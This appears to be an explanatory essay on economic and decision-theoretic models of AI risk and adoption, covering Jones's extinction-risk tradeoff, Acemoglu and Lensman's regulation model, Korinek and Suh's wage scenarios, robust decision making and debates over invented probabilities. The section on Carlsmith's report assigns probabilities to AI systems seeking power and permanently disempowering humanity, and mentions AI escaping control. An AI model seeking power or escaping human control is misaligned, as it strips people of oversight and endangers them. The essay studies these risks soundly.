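When a model leaves out the outcome of interest, researchers can add it. Jones's model, which Jones (2024) later published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, assumes that AI raises consumption by *g* = 10 percent for every year that society uses it and causes extinction with a yearly probability δ. Society should keep using it until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones puts *v* at about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises and they have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value. If consumption today counts as 1, *v* is 6 + ln *c* when γ is 1 and 7*c* − 1 when γ is 2.

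With δ at 1 percent, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. To get there, consumption must grow 55-fold if γ is 1, but by only 57 percent if γ is 2. The table shows the results of the same rule for other levels of risk.

| Yearly risk | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
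| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If the annual risk from using the AI is above 1.7 percent (10 percent divided by 6), using it is never worthwhile, whatever γ is. Below that threshold, a safer technology leads society to accept more total risk, because society uses it for longer.

In a second version, society takes the risk once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting for 10 percent growth or for infinite consumption, with and without medical advances that halve mortality and so raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

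| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds little to a comfortable life, so living longer is a far better reason to take the risk. Giving more weight to future generations widens this difference. In one of Jones's examples, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if people don't live longer and raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they do.

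Few people would accept that last figure, and one reason to distrust it is that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and accounting for this would lower all these limits. The model also leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait.

### Waiting to learn whether a technology is safe

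Waiting is the subject of a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy but may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming at all. If μ is the probability that one is coming and λ is the rate at which it would then arrive, μ changes at the rate

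−λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so μ falls to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology once

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*_O) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*_N)]

Here *O* and *N* are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, *g*_O and *g*_N are their growth rates, η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, *D* is the damage as a multiple of *N*, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain and the right side is the expected loss.

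Acemoglu and Lensman set η at 50 percent, ρ at 4 percent and *g*_O at 2 percent, let *D* range from 1 to 5 across sectors, and start both technologies at the same level. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

| Growth with the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
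|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors, because the technology's abilities can do more harm and the harm keeps growing. Raising the growth rate *g*_N from 2.6 to 3.8 percent reduces ρ − *g*_N from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, so lasting damage of a given initial size weighs seven times as much. If damage is small compared with output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

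The starting probability of 20 percent is double the median extinction risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. If it were 5 percent, full adoption would take about 24 years at the lower growth rate and 35 at the higher one. The condition makes sense only if *g*_N is below ρ, so it doesn't apply to explosive growth at a 4 percent discount rate.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. If people discover harms only through use, they learn nothing by keeping the technology out of every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

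The conclusion about regulation depends less on the exact numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early, and a single tax can't correct this if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. A government can improve on no regulation by letting firms in low-risk sectors decide when to adopt the technology and banning it in high-risk sectors until the danger looks small enough.

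### Scenarios without probabilities

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) does not address how likely AGI is. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. As computing advances, machines can do more complex tasks. The effect on wages depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity and how many tasks are among the most complex.

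| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks become automatable soon, but a long tail remains | collapse, then recover |

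Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. In the basic model, a unit of capital does as much of an automatable task as a worker does. People lose their scarcity once the share of automatable tasks exceeds

*K* / (*K* + *L*)

because there are then too few machines for those tasks and too many people for the rest. If there are four units of capital for each worker, this happens at 80 percent. Keeping labour scarce at 90 percent takes nine units per worker, and at 99 percent it takes 99. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, can keep wages growing, and slowing automation can benefit workers at the cost of a growing share of output.

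A government can't tell from the scenarios which one to prepare for. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes from the differences between the scenarios that policy should be adaptive. This is sensible if the government can adapt quickly enough, which is much less certain if it has five years than if it has 20.

### Mapping an argument

If the disagreement is about a chain of reasoning, researchers can write down each claim, connect it to the claims it supports, and give it a probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier claims were true.

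| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and acts on its own by 2070 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some such systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. Lowering the probability of every step by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 1.6 percent, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100 percent, would increase it to 13 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10 percent.

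A map also separates whether a claim is true from whether it matters. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI will be easy to improve once it reaches human level. They think the human brain has a 90 percent chance of being just a larger ape brain if AI is easy to improve, and a 60 percent chance if it is hard. If neuroscientists then make them 90 percent sure of the claim about brains, their estimate that AI will be easy to improve rises only from 50 to 56 percent, so further argument about that claim would be a waste of time.

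The main weakness of a single chain is that it covers only one route to the outcome, so multiplying the probabilities of its steps tends to underestimate the total probability. Yudkowsky complains that when he describes one way AI could escape control, people treat it as essential to his view and assume that any flaw in it refutes him. A map can include several routes, but nobody can list them all.

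### Choosing policies that work in many models

Robust decision making is a method for deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines as a situation where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes use it to ask which actions today will serve our long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. Analysts propose a plan, test it in many plausible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it.

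Jones's model can illustrate the idea. Suppose a government doesn't know whether γ is 1 or 2, or whether the yearly risk is 1 or 2 percent. It considers never using the AI, using it for 4.5 years, or using it for 40. The table shows expected welfare compared with never using the AI.

| Model | 4.5 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, risk 1% | +2.8% | +12% |
| γ = 2, risk 1% | +1.4% | −22% |
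| γ = 1, risk 2% | −1.8% | −25% |
| γ = 2, risk 2% | −3.1% | −48% |

Using the AI for 40 years is the best plan in the first model and by far the worst in the other three. Using it for 4.5 years leaves welfare at most 8 percent below the best plan in any of the four models, compared with up to 10 percent for never using it and up to 48 percent for using it for 40 years. A cautious government could choose 4.5 years without deciding which model is right.

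The choice of futures still matters. If the government adds a yearly risk of 5 percent to the list, 4.5 years of use can reduce welfare by about 15 percent, and never using the AI becomes the safer plan. Leaving that future out in effect gives it a probability of zero. Robust decision making reduces the need for probabilities, but someone must still judge which futures are plausible enough to test.

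### Are invented numbers worse than none?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that people often attach probabilities to unique events without any basis for them. One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid the compound where Osama bin Laden was thought to be hiding. Obama's advisers gave widely different probabilities that bin Laden was there, and Obama felt that the numbers hid the uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. Kay and King prefer to start by asking what is going on, and then look for plans that would still work if something unexpected happened.

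In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. Predictions can also make political disputes worse. In an interview with Scientia (2018), Lempert says that people embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer.

Defenders of quantification answer that people who refuse to give a number still rely on an unstated guess, and that stating it would let others dispute it. For example, someone who accepts Jones's assumptions about growth and the value of life, and wants to use the AI, must believe that the yearly risk is below 1.7 percent, even if they never say so.

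Both sides are partly right, because an invented number can serve different purposes. Jones's risk figures show that moving from 1 to 2 percent can reduce 40 years of AI use to none. That is a real finding about how much depends on the risk, and he needed numbers to make it. But a government can't use the figures to decide whether to use AI for 40 years, since he had no evidence for either percentage. Invented numbers are most dangerous when people repeat a result without its inputs. "Forty years to full adoption" sounds like a discovery, but a different starting guess about the risk of disaster nearly halves the time.

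A qualitative answer is better than a numerical one when the direction of an effect is much clearer than its size, or when plausible inputs give such different answers that any single figure would mislead. For example, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) deliberately leaves people's preferences and market structure unspecified. It assumes that AI software becomes abundant while the chips and robots it runs on remain scarce, so the owners of that equipment receive a growing share of all income, approaching 100 percent. Policies that spread the ownership or the income of capital can therefore reduce inequality permanently, while a tax on wages would raise a shrinking share of national income.

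This conclusion does not depend on an estimated growth rate or date, but it does assume that AI remains under human control and that the government can still tax the owners. A government can use it to decide which kind of tax to prepare, but will need numerical estimates to set the rate.
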